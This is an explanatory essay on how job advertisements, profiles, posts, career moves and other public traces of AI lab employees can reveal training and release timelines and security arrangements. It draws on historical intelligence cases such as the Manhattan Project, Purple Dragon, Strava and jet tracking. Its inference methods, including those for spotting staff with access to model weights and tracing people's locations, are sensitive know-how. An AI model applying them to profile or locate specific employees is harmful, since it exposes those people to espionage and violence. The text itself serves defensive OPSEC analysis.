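# What public traces of AI lab employees reveal about training timelines and security

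## What are staff-related public traces, and who reads them?

Frontier labs, the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level, publish little about when they will train or release their next model, and less about how they protect it. Outsiders estimate both from *staff traces*, which are public information that a lab's employees produce or that concerns them and their jobs. Staff traces include professional profiles, online posts, podcast interviews, author credits, conference talks and the labs' job advertisements.

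An invented lab, Larkmere, advertises in March for a launch manager on a contract that runs to the end of June. In April one of its engineers changes the job title on a professional profile from "pretraining" (the long first stage of training on large amounts of data) to "post-training" (the later work that shapes a model's behaviour and skills). In May a conference removes a Larkmere research lead from its programme for the second week of June. The launch may not involve a model, the engineer may just have changed teams, and the research lead may have withdrawn because a child is ill, but a reader who sees all three items will still guess that Larkmere finished pretraining in early spring and plans to release a model in June.

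This is the *mosaic effect*, in which harmless items reveal something sensitive once somebody combines them. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, considers the idea uncontroversial as a statement of fact, but observes that people in legal disputes over national security mostly use it as an argument. Because almost any item could belong to some mosaic, a lab that followed the argument to its end would publish nothing about its staff.

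What the reader of the Larkmere items did was *open-source intelligence* (OSINT), the collection and analysis of publicly available information to answer a specific question. The official American definition, in ODNI's *The IC OSINT Strategy 2024-2026*, also takes in information that is for sale, so a broker's data set counts as open even if few people ever pay for it. (ODNI is the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies.)

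A *side channel* is an indirect signal that varies with a hidden activity. The term comes from computer security. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, gives the example of an attacker who infers a secret key from a machine's running time or power consumption. Reworr, a researcher at Palisade Research, applied the idea to people and compared it to estimating a factory's output from its electricity use. OpenAI's safety testers get a new model a few weeks before launch, and Reworr checked whether about thirty of them posted less on Twitter in those weeks. They posted slightly less, but the dip was too weak to rely on. Unlike a mosaic, which needs several pieces, a single side channel can in principle be enough if it follows the hidden activity closely.

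### Who controls a trace

A different party produced each of the three Larkmere items. The most useful way to sort staff traces is by who produced them, because that determines who can correct or withdraw them.

Employees control their own profiles, posts and personal websites, and most of what they tell an interviewer, and they use these for their own purposes. NDTV Profit's *LinkedIn Time Travel* reports on a study of tens of millions of profiles by the National Bureau of Economic Research and the labour-data firm Revelio Labs. The study found that 19.7% of users had changed the title or description of a job after leaving it, on average about four years later, and many of them did so to add AI keywords. The figure concerns past jobs, so it does not directly discredit a change to a current title such as the Larkmere engineer's. But it suggests that people keep profiles to impress their next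 employer, so a profile may not be a reliable record of someone's work.

A lab controls its job advertisements, team pages, press statements, and the lists of authors and testers attached to its papers and model documentation, and can review them all before publication. But few good candidates answer an advertisement with no information about the work, so some detail nearly always remains after review.

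Third parties hold all the other traces: conferences that publish programmes, vendors that advertise their customers, recruiters, podcast hosts and data brokers. Neither the employee nor the lab can count on getting these traces corrected. The LinkedIn study illustrates the difficulty, since nobody can detect an edited profile without a dated copy of the earlier version. Deleting a line today does not remove it from copies that others already hold. Some traces belong to more than one class. When a lab's manager appears on a supplier's podcast, the employee chooses the words, the employer presumably agrees to the appearance, and the supplier owns the recording.

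### Traces and leaks

A *leak* is confidential information that a person or a technical error discloses directly, whereas a trace requires the reader to infer the confidential part. This distinction doesn't depend on where the information appears. For the Axios article *AI employees sound alarm*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources, who told her that Anthropic and OpenAI hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. This is a leak, even though anyone can read the article. In the same article, an Anthropic spokesperson said that the company had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security. This official disclosure gave outsiders information about both the timeline and security without requiring any inference.

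One document can contain both a trace and a leak. The Daily Dot's *TikToker Uncovers Candidate Names in Recruiting Job Listings* reports a claim, which the outlet could not verify, that 110 of a recruiting firm's 133 online job listings still contained internal notes, some with candidates' full names. The firm has no stated connection to AI labs. If the claim is true, the listings were ordinary traces and the notes were accidental leaks.

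The distinction between leaks and traces matters because a leak is only as reliable as its source's access and honesty, while the value of a trace depends on the reasoning that somebody builds on it. Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* (2026) describes how a rumour usually spreads online. An account with a record of accurate leaks posts something, a larger account picks it up, and writers, investors and chief executives add their own guesses. In one case, an OpenAI employee's post about Codex, the company's coding product, set off speculation about the release date of the Astra model, and some people resorted to numerology. Readers who see a rumour late in this process can hardly tell whether it began with a leak, a trace or nothing.

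### What "the training timeline" can mean

The question "when is Larkmere training its next model?" has several correct answers, depending on which stage of development is meant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides development into stages, from data collection to updates after release, and notes that they often overlap. The table below adapts these stages to the questions outsiders ask.

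| Stage | What the lab does | What an outsider may want to date |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and hiring | Recruits, gathers and cleans data, secures computing power | The start of the project |
| Pretraining | Runs vast amounts of data through the model, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips | The start or end of the large run |
| Post-training | Refines the resulting base model with selected examples and rewards, and alternates this with tests | The point at which the model gained its final skills |
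| Internal use | Lets employees work with the model, including on AI research | The first day on which anyone could put the new capability to work |
| Outside testing | Gives selected testers access so that they can look for faults and dangers | The last weeks before a launch |
| Release | Opens the model to customers or the public | Launch day |

The gaps between these dates can be long. *How useful is the information you get*, a post by Buck and Anders for the AI safety group Redwood Research, recalls that OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it and kept its first reasoning model, o1, secret for ten months. Someone who correctly dated the end of GPT-4's pretraining and took it as a sign of imminent release would have been wrong by more than half a year. Buck and Anders think competition has since shortened the wait. Anthropic published test results for its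 Mythos model one month after employees began using it, when it had no plans to release the model.

A lab may also never release a model. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a company can keep a model internal for its whole lifetime. Mills's sources say people inside and around Anthropic and OpenAI are now debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. If the labs did this, even good evidence that a training run had ended would no longer suggest that a launch was near.

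### What counts as a security arrangement

A security arrangement is any measure a lab uses to control who can reach its secrets, buildings or people. Access rules determine which employees can open which code and documents. Personnel vetting covers checks before hiring and watching for insider risk afterwards. Physical protection means guards, badges and closed-off rooms. Executive protection adds bodyguards, travel planning and threat monitoring.

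Much of this exists to protect a model's weights and a lab's know-how. Weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. RAND, a US research organisation, likens them to the crown jewels, because a thief who has them can abuse the model almost without restraint. RAND's later report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, notes that a lab's techniques are spread across code, documents, conversations and employees' heads. This makes them far harder to contain than weights, which a lab can gather in one place and lock up. The report counts 44 ways of attacking this know-how. Its main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means each employee sees only what the job requires, and its higher levels of protection add isolated systems and facilities.

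RAND grades the protection of model weights by the attacker it should withstand. According to *Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, a lab at level one can at best keep out amateurs, level three should withstand organised cybercriminals or insiders, and level five should withstand a state attacking a priority target. Outsiders try to infer which level a lab has reached.

Daniel Boguslaw, a reporter for the *Prospect*, described how Anthropic monitors threats and protects travelling executives, drawing on job advertisements and a podcast in which two of its security managers talked with the head of a supplier. One advertisement sought a specialist to track terrorism, crime, activism and the targeting of AI companies by states. It listed open-source intelligence (OSINT) among the duties, so Anthropic wanted to hire someone to read public traces. Boguslaw concludes that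 the company is building a system to watch dissent. Anthropic did not answer his request for comment. The advertisement is good evidence that the company wanted those duties done, but it does not show how much of the work concerns peaceful protesters and how much concerns people planning violence.

### Why labs keep both confidential

Labs keep training timelines private mainly for commercial reasons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and a rival who knows the launch date can time its own announcement to spoil the effect. The report also accepts that companies sometimes have to withhold information to protect trade secrets. Labs keep security details private because a description of their defences would help attackers get past them. Governments have an interest in this secrecy too. *OpenAI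 Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters article published by NDTV, describes AI as a strategic asset that US companies are under pressure to protect from foreign rivals. It also notes that in January a federal jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of AI secrets on behalf of China.

The labs' researchers, however, come from an academic field that discusses its work openly. According to the same article, OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep some of that culture to attract staff and encourage new ideas. The chance to give talks, publish papers and write posts is part of what they offer recruits.

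Secrecy also has a downside for the public. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that governments and the public generally lack basic visibility into the models that labs use internally. Formal disclosure is closing some of this gap. California's SB 53, for example, requires companies to report to the state every three months on the risks of such models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) goes further, setting out what labs should disclose about capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance, and the risks of disclosing each. Such reports may go privately to a regulator, in which case everyone else still has to rely on public traces.

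### Who reads them, and for what

Rivals want to know when a launch is coming and roughly who works on what, partly so that they can hire those people. Buck and Anders say that some labs are good at following rumours about their competitors, and one of the two often hears gossip about one company from friends at another. Investors care about launch dates because new models bring in revenue. Journalists look for stories and for ways to check what a source has told them, and they are often interested in security because it shows how a powerful company behaves.

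The date a capability first existed is more useful to forecasters of AI progress than its launch date. Buck guesses, without much confidence, that working inside a lab would help him about as much as seeing public information and rumour 2.5 months early. If he is right, even a perfect reading of traces could hardly help a well-connected reader like him more than a job at the lab would. A rival planning a launch might find two weeks of advance warning plenty.

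Foreign intelligence services want the technology itself, and public traces are mainly useful to them for identifying people with access to it. NDTV Profit's *Sex, Bribes And Spies*, citing a *Wall Street Journal* report, describes briefings in which OpenAI warned employees about friendly strangers and romantic approaches and advised them to keep a low profile outside the office. Staff at Anthropic and Google reportedly received similar warnings.

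Treaty verifiers are a potential future audience for staff traces. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes institutions modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors under such a treaty would look for undeclared training, so they would care far more about when pretraining starts than when a model launches. Staff traces could at most help them decide where to investigate.

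Some readers mean harm. In April 2026 somebody tried to firebomb the house of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later, according to The Currency's *The AI backlash has tech executives fearing for their lives*, a man got into Anthropic's lobby with an envelope bearing an executive's name and told a guard that the executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. The encounter ended without violence. Traces that place a person at a particular location and hour are the most useful to a violent reader, and forecasters and investors need that detail least.

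Labs face all of these readers at once, and can deal with them through *operational security* (OPSEC), the practice of finding and reducing the observable signs from which an adversary could infer protected facts. The US military developed it during the Vietnam War. NIST's *operations security (OPSEC)* definition concerns "generally unclassified evidence" of sensitive activities, which ordinary secrecy rules don't cover. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-13.3* lists social media, location tags and contract notices among the weak points. OPSEC starts with a list of *critical information*, the facts an organisation most needs to keep from an adversary. Larkmere's list might hold the release month and the names of the people who can copy the weights. Its advertisement, its engineer's profile and the conference programme are all worth checking for clues to the release month, but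 only the profile comes close to revealing who can copy the weights.

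## How did staff traces expose earlier secret projects?

Long before AI labs existed, outsiders guessed at secret projects from the habits of the people who worked on them. The best-known cases come from wartime physics, the Vietnam War, company takeovers and, more recently, fitness apps. Some are well documented and at least one is probably a legend, but people cite them all as proof that a clever reader can find out almost anything.

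### The missing fission papers

In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov and a colleague discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without any outside trigger. Two years later, as a lieutenant in the Red Army, Flyorov got hold of some recent foreign science journals. According to a popular account, Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* ("The Russian physicist Georgy Flyorov was born in 1913"), he noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from them. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb and were keeping their results secret, and he wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to build one too.

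Flyorov was right. The United States was then setting up the Manhattan Project, its programme to build an atomic bomb. American nuclear physicists were still at work but had stopped publishing, and their silence gave the project away. Flyorov could notice it only because he knew the field well enough to expect a steady supply of papers.

Some retellings add that no American responded to his own discovery, and that this silence helped convince the Soviets. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, repeats the claim but suggests that Americans had a good reason not to answer a Soviet paper, since the Soviet Union had signed a pact with Nazi Germany in 1939. They may also have been busy. One unanswered paper is weak evidence of secret work because it could easily have a harmless explanation, which is much harder to find when a whole subject vanishes from the journals at once.

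Flyorov's letter probably did not start the Soviet bomb programme on its own, though it often gets the credit. The Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, says that both Soviet scientists and intelligence reports on the Anglo-American project prompted Stalin to begin a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943. Even Scientific Russia's admiring account says that the army released Flyorov from the front in 1943 because intelligence had confirmed the Western work. Because Stalin had both leaks and Flyorov's inference, nobody can say what he would have done with the inference alone. Even with both, he did little at first. In 1944 Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific head, was still pleading with Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's security chief, for more support.

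### Magazine subscribers and government aircraft

American censors had a similar problem with fiction. John W. Campbell edited *Astounding Science Fiction*, which had printed stories about atomic bombs for years. In an August 1945 *New Yorker* interview, he described getting a wartime censorship notice about atomic energy. He said he had replied that suddenly dropping the subject would look suspicious, and that the Army had agreed. *John W. Campbell and his Los Alamos Subscribers*, a thread on the Straight Dope message board, quotes the passage.

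The thread is mainly about a more famous story. Campbell supposedly boasted that he had known about the bomb project because so many of his subscribers had changed their address to Los Alamos, the New Mexico site where physicists designed the weapon. Address changes can reveal a project through *clustering*. Each one is unremarkable, but someone who sees all of them can tell that people with the same interests are moving to one place.

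A participant in the thread tried and failed to trace the boast, and thinks it resembles an urban legend. Nobody at Los Alamos had a mailing address there. Staff used a box number in Santa Fe, and their employers did not want them to mention Los Alamos at all. Some versions of the boast avoid this problem by adding the project's plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford.

The objection weakens the story but does not disprove it. The physicist Edward Teller confirmed that people at Los Alamos read the magazine, and a series of scientists all giving the same Santa Fe box might have looked even odder than a series of them moving to a small town. But this only shows that Campbell could have noticed something, and without a subscription record or a statement from the time, the story is an anecdote.

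A wrong inference in the same affair is better documented. In March 1944 *Astounding* printed "Deadline", a story by Cleve Cartmill that described separating uranium isotopes for use in a bomb. Berger (1984) recounts how agents from the Manhattan Project's security division went to ask Cartmill and Campbell where the idea had come from. Everyone the agents questioned insisted that the details had been public for years, and the authorities let the matter drop. Because the agents knew the secret, they suspected a leak when Cartmill had only used published science.

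Aircraft tracking can test how well clustering works. In *The Real First Class*, Strohmeier, Smith and colleagues tracked 542 aircraft belonging to 113 governments, using the signals that planes send to air traffic control. Their program flagged whenever aircraft from at least five governments landed within about 110 kilometres of one another. They tuned it on the five EU summits of 2016, then ran it on 18 months of data. It found 65 clusters, 47 of which matched public meetings such as summits and the World Economic Forum in Davos.

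The other 18 clusters matched nothing in the news, though some may have been confidential meetings. The researchers suggest that others were coincidences or private trips, since most of these clusters were in London and most of the visitors came from the Middle East. More than a quarter of all the clusters therefore had no confirmed explanation, even though the study covered only government planes. Magazine subscribers change address for far more reasons than governments send planes to the same city, so more of the clusters in subscriber data may be coincidences.

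### What the enemy learned from American routine

OPSEC began when the US tried to find out how the enemy in Vietnam knew about air raids in advance. The main source is *PURPLE DRAGON* (1993), a partly declassified history by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government.

By the summer of 1966 American bombing was doing less damage than commanders had expected. NSA analysts had noticed that short, formulaic radio messages matched planned raids on North Vietnam. The decisive evidence was that the messages stopped when the bombing paused between 24 December 1965 and 31 January 1966. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, slammed his fist on the desk and shouted, "Goddam it, we've been penetrated!" when he heard about this.

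Other officers doubted that spies or broken codes could explain it, because they assumed that the enemy could not read the best American ciphers and had too few agents to learn of every operation. That left the possibility that American forces were giving themselves away. In December 1966, survey teams with the cover name Purple Dragon began to follow operations step by step from planning to completion, as an adversary might see them, paying particular attention to details that seemed insignificant.

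Routine air safety procedures were one likely source of leaks about B-52 raids on South Vietnam. Because the bombers crossed civilian airspace, staff filed flight plans and reserved altitudes to prevent collisions. Air traffic centres then told all their neighbours when and where each flight would enter and leave their zones, which gave anyone listening the outline of a raid.

The results were good by the measure NSA had. In December 1966, two North Vietnamese radio stations sent alerts before 34% of B-52 strikes, on average eight and a half hours ahead. In April 1967, after the changes, they sent alerts before 5%, with less than half an hour's notice. But NSA could count alerts only from the two stations it had identified, and the enemy had other sources. American forces broadcast warnings of coming B-52 strikes to their own side, and enemy units listened in and learned of almost every strike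 ten to thirty minutes before the bombs fell.

A trace is only worth removing if the adversary cannot get the same information elsewhere. For the fighter-bomber raids on North Vietnam, the teams recommended nothing major beyond the changes they had already proposed, because enemy radar could see the planes coming. New radio procedures for refuelling aircraft would have made the work harder without reducing the enemy's warning time by much.

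Prisoners later explained how much the enemy learned from routine, the regular steps that came before an operation. A captured North Vietnamese lieutenant colonel listed the signs that an American ground attack was coming: movements of troops and supplies, new units, certain reconnaissance aircraft, more patrols and more radio traffic. He had also noticed that the gaps between operations in any one area were fairly constant, so he could estimate when the next attack was due by counting the days since the last one.

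The Americans had also underestimated how many enemy personnel were intercepting communications inside South Vietnam. Their best estimate had been no more than 300. After US troops captured most of one interception unit and some 2,000 documents in 1969, the estimate rose to between 4,000 and 5,000.

A break in routine can be just as informative. In April 1775 General Gage, the British governor of Massachusetts, planned a surprise march to destroy rebel weapons at Concord. He took his best infantry off their regular duties, officially for drill, and the next day the navy moved its boats to the shore. Boston's rebel leaders noticed and sent Paul Revere to warn their colleagues the same day, and people in Concord began to cart the weapons away. The rebels had the timing roughly right but did not know the target, so when the troops moved, Revere and a second rider had to prepare for both a raid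 on Concord and an attempt to arrest two rebel leaders in Lexington.

Before the Vietnam War ended, the Joint Staff required every US command in the world to run a programme similar to Purple Dragon, and President Reagan later extended the requirement to all government bodies with a national security mission. Commanders had always tried to hide their intentions, but Purple Dragon introduced a method that people could apply consistently, as *The National OPSEC Program*, an article in an NSA journal, explains. A version of that method is still in use.

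### Company jets and takeovers

Companies keep merger talks secret for legal and commercial reasons, but executives still have to travel to them. In spring 2019 the oil company Occidental was trying to buy a rival, Anadarko. A research firm saw in flight data that Occidental's jet had flown to Omaha, the investor Warren Buffett's home town. On 29 April the firm suggested to clients that Buffett's company might be about to invest in Occidental. The next day Buffett's company announced a $10 billion investment. The jet then flew to Paris, shortly before Occidental announced it would sell Anadarko's African assets to the French company Total for $8.8 billion.

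Some hedge funds pay more than $100,000 a year for jet-tracking data. The Occidental case looked like a success for them, but the analysts interviewed for The National's *Jet tracking can prove a gift for hedge funds* called the record before it poor. One of them recalled the excitement when a company's jet set off for New York. The company was holding an investor conference there, and the analyst already had an appointment to meet with it at the event.

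To go beyond anecdotes, Strohmeier and colleagues collected records of 12,008 flights by the jets of 36 large companies and identified seven takeovers of European businesses by these companies. In all seven cases, the buyer's jet had landed within 100 kilometres of the target's headquarters in the year before the takeover was announced. In the last month before the announcement, the buyers made three such landings on average, compared with 0.4 for jets belonging to 31 companies that had made no such purchase.

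That is a real difference, but there are only seven cases and they vary widely. One buyer made 12 of the 21 landings in the month before the announcement. Two buyers did not land near their target at all that month. A third had been visiting two or three times a month all year, so an observer would have learned nothing from its two visits just before the deal. Visits rose visibly that month in four of the seven takeovers.

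The larger problem is that Strohmeier and colleagues started from deals they already knew about. An investor sees only the landings and has to infer whether there is a deal. To do that, he needs to know how often a company's jet makes three trips in a month to a city where the company then buys nothing, and the study gives no figure for this. The researchers accept that false positives are possible and suggest that investors could reduce them by considering whether a purchase would make business sense.

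Research on takeover rumours gives some idea of how common false alarms may be. *Predicting Status of Pre and Post M&A Deals Using Machine Learning* (2021) cites a study by Gao and Oler in which only 12.6% of rumoured takeovers led to an announcement within 70 trading days. A jet in Omaha may be better evidence than a rumour, but an investor who sees a suspicious flight should probably still expect no deal. The same paper cites Tang and Xu, who studied share prices that rose before takeovers became public and linked the rises to insider trading rather than good guesses by the market. Some investors who seem to have read the signs well may therefore have acted on leaked information.

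Companies can defend themselves by meeting in a neutral city or hiring a jet. Many instead have their planes removed from flight-tracking websites, as was the case for 56% of the business aircraft the Oxford team sampled. The team considers this a poor defence because other sources still carry the data and enthusiasts take more interest in a plane once they notice it has been hidden.

### Runs, CVs and flashcards

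Phones and watches let staff leave traces without writing anything down. In late 2017 the fitness app Strava published a world map of its users' exercise. The map named nobody, but in January 2018 an Australian student, Nathan Ruser, pointed out that it showed military bases in places such as Afghanistan and Syria. Few local people used the app, so the soldiers' running routes stood out on an almost empty map. The locations of many bases were already known, but the paths people regularly took inside them mostly weren't. In August 2018 the Pentagon told personnel in operational areas to switch off location features on their devices.

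The French newspaper *Le Monde* has since published a series called "StravaLeaks", including reports on the bodyguards of several presidents, whose exercise records gave clues to where those presidents were staying. In March 2026 it located the aircraft carrier *Charles de Gaulle* in the eastern Mediterranean after a young officer ran seven kilometres on deck and posted the run publicly. Gizmodo reported that a satellite image from about an hour later showed the carrier roughly six kilometres from the run. The ship may have moved in that time, or the officer may have been on another vessel, since The Maritime Executive reported that he was on either the carrier or one of its escorts.

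President Macron had ordered the carrier to the Mediterranean ten days earlier, and Task & Purpose notes that only its exact position was secret. A position goes out of date within hours, but the sailor's exercise history remained available, and *Le Monde* used it to place him off the Normandy coast and then in Copenhagen in February. Anyone who had found his profile before March could have waited for his next run to learn where he was.

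In 2015 the activist group Transparency Toolkit launched ICWatch, a searchable collection of tens of thousands of public profiles and CVs of people who said they worked in intelligence. Some had listed the code names of surveillance programmes among their skills, presumably to impress recruiters. A reader could compare many such entries to guess what a programme did and which contractors worked on it. Those guesses are hard to check because the agencies did not confirm them and people exaggerate on CVs. WikiLeaks took over hosting the collection after the group received threats.

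The most serious of the digital cases needed hardly any inference. In 2021 the investigative group Bellingcat found that American soldiers who guarded nuclear weapons in Europe had been studying with public flashcard apps. Their cards covered security procedures and which bases and shelters held weapons. Governments had long refused to confirm officially that the weapons were at those bases. The cards disappeared after Bellingcat asked the authorities for comment, though some had been online for years. They were a leak because they stated the protected facts outright, but the soldiers do not seem to have meant to disclose anything when they used a convenient tool to memorise a lot of material.

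### Pizza at the Pentagon

A popular theory holds that pizza deliveries to the Pentagon rise just before a military crisis because staff are working late. The theory comes largely from Frank Meeks, who owned Domino's outlets around Washington. He told reporters that orders from government buildings had jumped before Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 and again before the Gulf War. More recently, an account on X has posted about how busy pizza places near the Pentagon appear to be, based on online information. In June 2025, it reported a surge shortly before news broke of Israel's attack on Iran.

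Food orders could be a side channel, because people who work late have to eat. But Meeks told his story after the events, and he had a commercial interest in it because he sold pizza. The modern version counts customers in restaurants that also serve the general public, so a big game on television can raise the count too. The Pentagon has also pointed out that its staff can buy pizza inside the building.

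Above all, the famous examples leave out the busy evenings when nothing happened. Suppose an account reports unusual activity on two evenings a week, and eight sudden military crises occur in a year. By chance alone, about two of those crises will fall on evenings when the account reports a surge. Those two posts will spread widely, and hardly anyone will look up the other hundred or so. The pizza theory may still be partly true, but a few striking matches cannot establish it.

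### How readers got it right, and which guesses survive

In all the cases that depended on inference, whoever read the traces compared what staff were doing with what they would normally do. Flyorov knew how much physicists usually published, and the North Vietnamese officer knew how long the Americans usually waited between attacks. Ruser could pick out the soldiers because almost nobody around them used the app. The hedge fund analyst who got excited about New York lacked this kind of knowledge or had forgotten to use it. Hiding a trace can also create a new one if the reader knows what used to be there, as happened with the fission papers and can happen when a jet vanishes from a tracking site.

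The people who left these traces mostly had sensible reasons for what they were doing. Flight plans prevent collisions, exercise keeps sailors fit, and a detailed CV helps its owner find work. This is partly why orders to be careful have a mixed record. The American restriction on location features did not apply to the French navy, but it came more than seven years before the French officer's run, and the danger was publicly known by then.

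We can't estimate the reliability of such inferences from these cases, because most of them became famous by being right. Judging a method only by examples that survived some kind of selection is called *survivorship bias*. If Flyorov had been wrong, his letter would probably be an obscure item in a Soviet archive. Many subjects must have disappeared from wartime journals because the researchers had joined the army or lost their funding, and nobody tells stories about readers who wrongly suspected a secret weapon in those cases.

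Flyorov sent his letter before he could have known the answer, and the research firm published its note on Occidental a day before the deal. These two guesses deserve more weight than Campbell's boast or Meeks's recollections, which reached the public only after the answer was known. But even a dated guess shows only one success unless its author also kept a record of the failed ones. NSA came closest to a proper count. It compared alerts with all B-52 strikes, so it knew how many strikes had gone ahead without an alert, but it published no figure for alerts that no strike followed.

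## Which staff traces bear on the timing of training and release?

The people who build a frontier model leave different traces at different stages of the work. An advertisement for a data-centre engineer can appear long before the model exists, while the names of its testers usually come out on launch day. The table lists the main kinds of trace in roughly the order a project would produce them. Hardly anyone has measured the delays, so the third column contains only reasonable expectations.

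| Trace | What may lie behind it | When it is likely to appear | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisements for chip, data-centre or data specialists | Preparation for a training run | Months or years before the run | General growth, replacing people who left, more capacity to serve customers |
| A new team or job title | A project that is starting or entering its next stage | Weeks or months after the change, if at all | Reorganisation, promotion, a more impressive name |
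| A researcher's move to another lab | A project starting at the new lab or ending at the old one | Days to months after the decision | Pay, a quarrel, illness, a wish to found a company |
| A post or interview about unreleased work | A model in training or testing | At once | Marketing, recruitment, guesswork, a project the lab later drops |
| Testers posting less than usual | The last weeks before a launch | During the testing | Holidays, conferences, parental leave, chance |
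| Credits for authors and testers | Work on a finished model | On launch day or later | Work on an earlier stage, credit given out of courtesy |

### Hiring for chips, buildings and data

Before a lab can train a larger model, it needs staff to obtain computing power and data. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, examines the positions that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind were advertising in early March 2026. OpenAI had 21 openings, about 3% of its total, for work on designing its own chips. Anthropic had none, but it wanted engineers to oversee data centres that outside firms design and build, and three lawyers to negotiate data-centre contracts. It was also hiring people to build practice environments for reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model tries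 a task repeatedly and receives rewards for success. xAI had 27 openings for people to produce or label data, work that other labs tend to outsource or advertise less.

These are good clues to how each lab plans to get its chips and data, but none of them shows when a model will be trained or released. A chip engineer who starts this spring may work on a chip that enters service years later and is then used to train several models, or used only to run models for customers. Even the number of hires is uncertain. Denain and Hutcheson point out that one advertisement can lead to one hire, ten or none, and that a team with 20 openings may be large and growing or may not exist yet.

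They find job advertisements most informative about new kinds of product, because an opening on an existing product could be for either a new feature or more work on an old one. The same is probably true of training. An outsider can easily notice a lab's first robotics team, but a lab that has trained four large models may need to hire few people for the fifth.

A rise in total job advertisements is an even poorer guide. Over the year before the study, sales and related jobs, including engineers who help customers adopt AI, grew from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's openings and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. Research made up only 12% and 7%, so a growing careers page at either lab would have reflected sales hiring more than preparation for a big training run.

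Wu, Denain and Ho (2026), in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, did the same for six Chinese companies in June. Three startups, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, were hiring people to build, buy or run data centres, which suggests they no longer want to depend entirely on rented computing power. ByteDance asked for experience with Nvidia's software in one advertisement and gave preference to people who knew Chinese chips in another. Wu and colleagues conclude that the Chinese labs still rely on Nvidia and are exploring alternatives. They add that advertisements can't show how far the labs have got, because that requires figures on how much computing power they have and what they use it for.

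One Chinese job advertisement roughly dated a training project. Z.ai told applicants that in early 2026 its team had developed and published GLM-Image, an image model trained entirely on Chinese chips. But companies normally advertise finished work to applicants, so the model was already out by the time they could read this. Hiring in China may also be seasonal for reasons unrelated to models, since nearly a fifth of the engineering openings were for students and recent graduates, whose recruitment presumably follows the academic year.

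### New teams and new titles

A new team can release its first model soon after it forms. Pastis (2023), in *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.’*, reported the announcement of xAI on 12 July 2023. According to Fortune (2024), the company released its chatbot, Grok, at the end of that year, less than six months later. However, *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) dates the founding of xAI to March 2023 and lists two of its co-founders as starting in May. An outsider counting from the announcement would have underestimated the time the team needed by up to four months.

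One company's delay also doesn't reliably predict another's. In June 2024 Ilya Sutskever, until then OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence, whose stated aim was to build a safe superintelligence before selling anything. A reader who applied xAI's timetable would have expected the company to release a chatbot around the end of 2024, even though it had said it would not make one.

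Within an established lab, a change of job title might indicate the stage of training, such as the Larkmere engineer's move from "pretraining" to "post-training". If a dozen colleagues made the same change within a month, the end of a large run would be a natural explanation, but so would a reorganisation that merged the two teams. People also update their profiles when it suits them, so a dozen changes may appear in the same month because the lab announced promotions or a rival started recruiting.

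Team names are partly branding. In March 2026 OpenAI decided to rename its product organisation "AGI Deployment", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a loosely defined term for AI that can do most things people can.) The new name on employees' profiles would show only that a department had been renamed, though an outsider might conclude that OpenAI had built AGI and was about to release it.

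### Moves between labs

Career moves are worth checking for clues about timing because researchers take knowledge with them, and some may wait for a project to finish before they leave. *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan's report from a British business school, has the most extensive map of such moves. It connects about 60 people, most of them in leading positions, with about 40 organisations. A line on the map can stand for a job, a research collaboration or an investment. OpenAI is at the centre, with more of these people joining or leaving it than any other organisation.

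The map can show where expertise is collecting. From October 2024, several people who had led the post-training of OpenAI's GPT-4o model left to set up Thinking Machines Lab, so the new company was presumably strong in post-training from the start. But the map doesn't show when the company would train a model. Its dates are for jobs and company foundings, and it uses similar lines for investors and engineers.

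In January 2026 three of those founders returned to OpenAI together. Fletcher and Khan think the new company may have run into obstacles, OpenAI may have made a better offer, or the three may have wanted its larger resources. They knew the names, dates and former jobs but could not tell which explanation was right, and inferring a training schedule from the same move would be much harder.

Frequent turnover also makes it harder to infer a launch from a departure. The founders of Thinking Machines Lab had spent about three to four years at OpenAI on average, and Anthropic's founders had left it after two to four. If Larkmere has 100 senior researchers and each stays for four years, about two will leave in an average month, so someone will probably leave in the month before any launch, as in most other months.

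Departures can also accompany either a finished model or a stalled project. If researchers stay until a model is finished, their leaving suggests that it is done. At xAI, however, the departures seem to have coincided with a stalled project. Fortune (2026) reported in March that nine of Musk's eleven co-founders had left since 2024, along with about a dozen senior engineers, and that the company had reportedly paused Macrohard, a project to build an AI agent that could do any white-collar job, as the project's leader left. A month earlier, Fortune (2026) had called the reasons for the exits unclear. Researchers across the industry were moving to rivals or founding companies, some people had left xAI for health reasons, and Musk had just merged it with his rocket company, SpaceX.

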